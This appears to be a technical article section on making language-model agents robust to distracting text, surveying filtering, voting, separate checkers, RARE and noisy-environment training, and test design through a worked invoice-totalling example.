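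They explain this by the way a model divides its attention. Each passage gets a share proportional to *e* raised to its score. In an illustration from the paper, the relevant passage scores 9 and each hard negative scores 8. With *n* hard negatives and nothing else in the prompt, the relevant passage's share is

*e*⁹ ÷ (*e*⁹ + *n* × *e*⁸) = 1 ÷ (1 + *n* ÷ *e*).

Removing 90 of 100 hard negatives raises the share from 2.6 per cent to only 21 per cent, and removing 99 raises it to 73 per cent. *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a study of filters for retrieved text, likewise reports that a single misleading document can clearly lower accuracy.

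Gao and colleagues also tested filtering. One prompt of about 131,000 tokens started with 80 per cent hard negatives, and they removed only those. Another started with 20 per cent hard negatives, and they removed only the random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until 47,000 tokens remained, so most of the gain came from shortening the prompt. Removing hard negatives was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3 per cent of the first prompt's added text and 97 per cent of the second's. A test of a filter therefore needs a control that removes the same amount of text at random.

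It is better to keep distractors out of the prompt in the first place. If the harness's file tool can select invoices by date, the agent can request this year's and never read the old one.

#### The same distractor can mislead the filter

Often no simple rule like a date range is available, so a model has to judge what is relevant. The distractor that misleads the solver can then mislead the filter too. For example, an agent that overlooks the date when adding up the invoices may also overlook it when selecting them.

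A small filter model may be worse at judging relevance. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues that this can mean relating three things at once, which may take more layers than a small model has. For example, if the request is for "this year's" invoices, a filter has to combine the request, the date on the invoice and today's date to exclude one from last year.

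Strong models also make mistakes when filtering the input. Lee and colleagues tested three methods that used Gemini 3 to improve the prompt or maintain notes for another model. None noticeably improved robustness. The methods often removed only some of the distractors and sometimes discarded information the task needed.

How much a filter helps depends on whether it fails on the same tasks as the agent. Suppose the agent would include the old invoice in 20 of 100 totals without the filter, and the filter fails to remove it from 12 of the 100 folders. If those 12 are all among the agent's 20 failures, 12 errors remain, compared with only about 2.4 (20 per cent of 12) if the failures are unrelated. A tester can measure the overlap by running the filter on the tasks that the agent got wrong.

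Writing the selection rule before the model reads the material may reduce the overlap. Cheng and colleagues tested a filter for failed drafts that works this way. On a small set of AIME 2025 problems with two wrong drafts, the filter raised Nemotron-32B's accuracy from 63.5 to 71.6 per cent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 56.7 to 54.3 per cent.

A harness could also run the filter only on risky prompts. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a simple classifier to predict failures from a model's internal state after its first layer. Flagging the tenth of prompts it rated riskiest caught about 26 per cent of the failures, compared with the 10 per cent expected from a random tenth. But irrelevant sentences were only one of the four kinds of damage in these prompts, and the mildest. Like masking attention heads, the method requires access to the model's internals.

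### Voting on several answers

A harness can sample several answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. It works well when the wrong answers differ from each other. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this for a 17.9-point gain on GSM8K in a 2023 study. But a distractor can pull every sample towards the same wrong answer.

Suppose the invoice agent works on 100 folders. In 80 of them, each sample has a 90 per cent chance of being right. In the other 20, an old invoice lowers the chance to 30 per cent, and every wrong answer includes that invoice. A single sample is right 78 per cent of the time on average. If each sample had a 78 per cent chance of being right on every folder, a vote among five independent samples would be right 93 per cent of the time. With the old invoices in 20 folders, the vote is right only 83 per cent of the time. With hundreds of samples,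 its accuracy falls to 80 per cent, because the vote is almost always right on the 80 ordinary folders and almost always wrong on the other 20.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how little correlated votes add. If the correlation between votes is γ, then *n* votes vary as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Voting has also failed on tasks without added distractors. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini samples scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for an ordinary single call. The samples often misread the video in the same way, such as by counting an object twice because it appeared in two shots.

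Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

Agreement between a model's answers may be less informative when the model reasons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model after correction for multiple comparisons.

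### Giving the checker a smaller context

A separate checker can work from a prompt that leaves out the agent's reasoning and failed attempts. For the invoices, the harness could show the checker one file at a time and ask only for its date and amount. A program would then select the invoices from the right year and add their amounts, so the checker would never have to decide whether the old invoice belongs in the total.

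Leaving too much out of the checker's input can hide the error. If the agent chooses what the checker receives, it may send only the invoices it counted, "40, 25, 35 and 60". The checker will correctly confirm that these add up to 160, but it can't detect that an invoice is missing. It is safer for the harness to take the evidence from the original files.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Chroma found that models did better with only the relevant part of a chat history, but its experiment didn't involve checking an answer. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to produce training data. It instructs a model repairing failed work to write a new test from the original task instead of reusing tests from the failed attempt. The paper's comparison of training methods doesn't isolate the effect of this instruction.

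### Training the model on distractors

Earlier experiments on GSM-DC, the maths problems built from graphs, showed that training on strong distractors could help a very small model. Lee and colleagues tried this on a wider range of tasks with a dataset called NoisyInstruct. Each example contains a question and its answer, and some also have a distractor, a hint or both. A hint is a passage of useful background that doesn't give the answer.

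They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries each question several times and earns a reward for correct answers. A model can answer correctly from memory without using the right source, so they added a second reward, called RARE (rationale-aware reward). The model earns it by copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning, which another language model checks against the reference.

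The table shows the results on NoisyBench with hard negatives. The paper again reports harmonic means, so the second column gives the arithmetic mean of the same eleven scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, harmonic mean | Qwen3-4B, ordinary mean | Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24.6 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 25.2 | 27.5 |
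| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 40.8 | 42.3 |
| Same reward plus RARE | 33.4 | 42.9 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made both models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from the reward for correct answers, and RARE added about 2 points. The larger model gained only 2.8 points in total, mostly from RARE.

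Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 24.6 in this table but 32.7 in the main results, although the appendix names the same version of the model for both. Its settings may have differed, so the gains are comparable only within this table. The paper also reports an average of 55.5 for RARE with random documents, but the eleven scores in that row average 44.6. The gain over no remedy is therefore 25 per cent rather than 55 per cent.

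The training and test distractors were of the same three kinds, and the researchers generated most of the hard negatives in the same way. The three retrieval datasets came with their own hard negatives. On these, training with RARE raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 3.2 points, compared with 11.7 on the six datasets with generated hard negatives. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 4.9 points on the retrieval datasets and 2.1 on the other six. The improvement therefore carries over to some extent to hard negatives from other sources, but the researchers did not test an entirely new kind of distractor.

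RARE should discourage a model from ignoring everything, since it rewards finding the helpful text. Scores also rose on questions without distractors, which suggests that the training didn't harm the model's ordinary use of the prompt. It also suggests that some of the gain on questions with distractors may come from extra practice at answering questions.

#### Training agents with noisy users and tools

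In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer-service and delivery tasks with simulated users and tools. A language model added noise to the users' messages and the tool results, as in AgentNoiseBench, which supplied the noisy test tasks. Of this noise, only the irrelevant information from users and the padding in tool results are clearly distractors.

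For each task, the agent made some attempts with noise and some without, and the training compared each attempt only with others of the same type. At most half of the attempts had noise. Once the noise lowered the success rate by less than 5 percentage points, it was made stronger and more frequent. The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates in per cent, averaged over six kinds of task.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
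|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with noise | 32.1 | 37.7 |

The middle row shows that ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for more than half of the 10.6-point improvement on noisy tasks, so noise in training accounts for less than half. The mixture of clean and noisy attempts also matters. On delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5 per cent with the full method, 16.0 after training without noise, and 13.3 when every training attempt had noise.

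According to the appendix, the training tasks came from the same two benchmarks and six domains as the test tasks, and had similar kinds of noise. Chen and colleagues also don't report separate results for each kind of noise. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain applies to distractors, or whether it carries over to a new kind. The agents probably hadn't started ignoring necessary instructions and tool results, because they also improved on tasks without noise.

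#### Training agents to recover

ReTerm trains an agent to continue from its own failed attempts. Xie and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on command-line tasks and saved the transcript and the state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model then took over from that point, told only that the attempt had failed. The researchers kept about 10,000 successful recoveries and trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 of them.

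In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent tried to recover from each saved failure 16 times and earned a reward when the finished task passed its tests. The failures came from recent versions of the agent, so it practised on the kinds of mistakes it was currently making. It also continued to practise tasks from the beginning.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, the original model solved 20.2 per cent. Training on the stronger model's recoveries raised this to 25.8 per cent, and the full method raised it to 34.8. With standard reinforcement learning in place of the recovery version, the model solved 28.0 per cent, only about six tasks fewer than with the full method. The trained agent also beat the original by 6.7 to 12.4 points in three harnesses that it hadn't trained with.

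However, these results don't show that the agent became better at resisting its failed attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2025, which involves no recovery, also rose from 73.3 to 93.3 per cent, so the training seems to have improved its general ability. Comparing both models' retries with and without the failed attempt in the transcript would measure this resistance directly. For four of the five types of error studied, the trained agent still recovered no more than 32 per cent of the time.

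### Testing for lost context and new distractors

A remedy that makes a model ignore more text has an advantage in a distractor test, because ignoring the added text is always correct there. The tester also needs items in which similar text matters. There are two easy ways to make them:

- Change the text. If the fourth invoice is dated this year instead of last year, the correct total becomes 160.
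- Change the request. With the original files, ask for last year's total. The correct answer is 60, and this year's invoices become the distractors.

The second method is stricter because the files stay the same. A filter can't pass both versions by learning what distractors usually look like.

The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for the first method.

| | Fourth invoice from last year | Fourth invoice from this year |
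|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 73 | 82 |
| Filter | 82 | 64 |

The filter raises accuracy by 9 points when the fourth invoice is irrelevant and lowers it by 18 when the invoice matters. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the invoice matters in fewer than one third of the agent's real tasks (9 ÷ (9 + 18)). Recording how often the filter keeps the invoice in each version would also help the tester separate the filter's mistakes from errors in the addition.

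The items should include needed text that looks like a side remark, such as a note that a credit cancels one of the invoices. The wording of the filtering prompt also matters. System 2 Attention's prompt for the trivia questions instructs the model to remove the user's opinions, which is reasonable when the opinion is a guess about a band member. The same prompt might remove "I think the July invoice is a duplicate", which the invoice agent should investigate.

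To test whether training carries over to new kinds of distractor, the tester can leave one kind out of the training data and use it only in the test. For example, the agent could train with random documents and old chats as distractors, then be tested with invoices from the wrong year. A second agent should train for equally long on the same tasks without distractors. If the first agent does better than the second only on the kinds of distractor it trained with, it has probably learned to recognise those kinds and may still include an invoice from the wrong year when adding up expenses.
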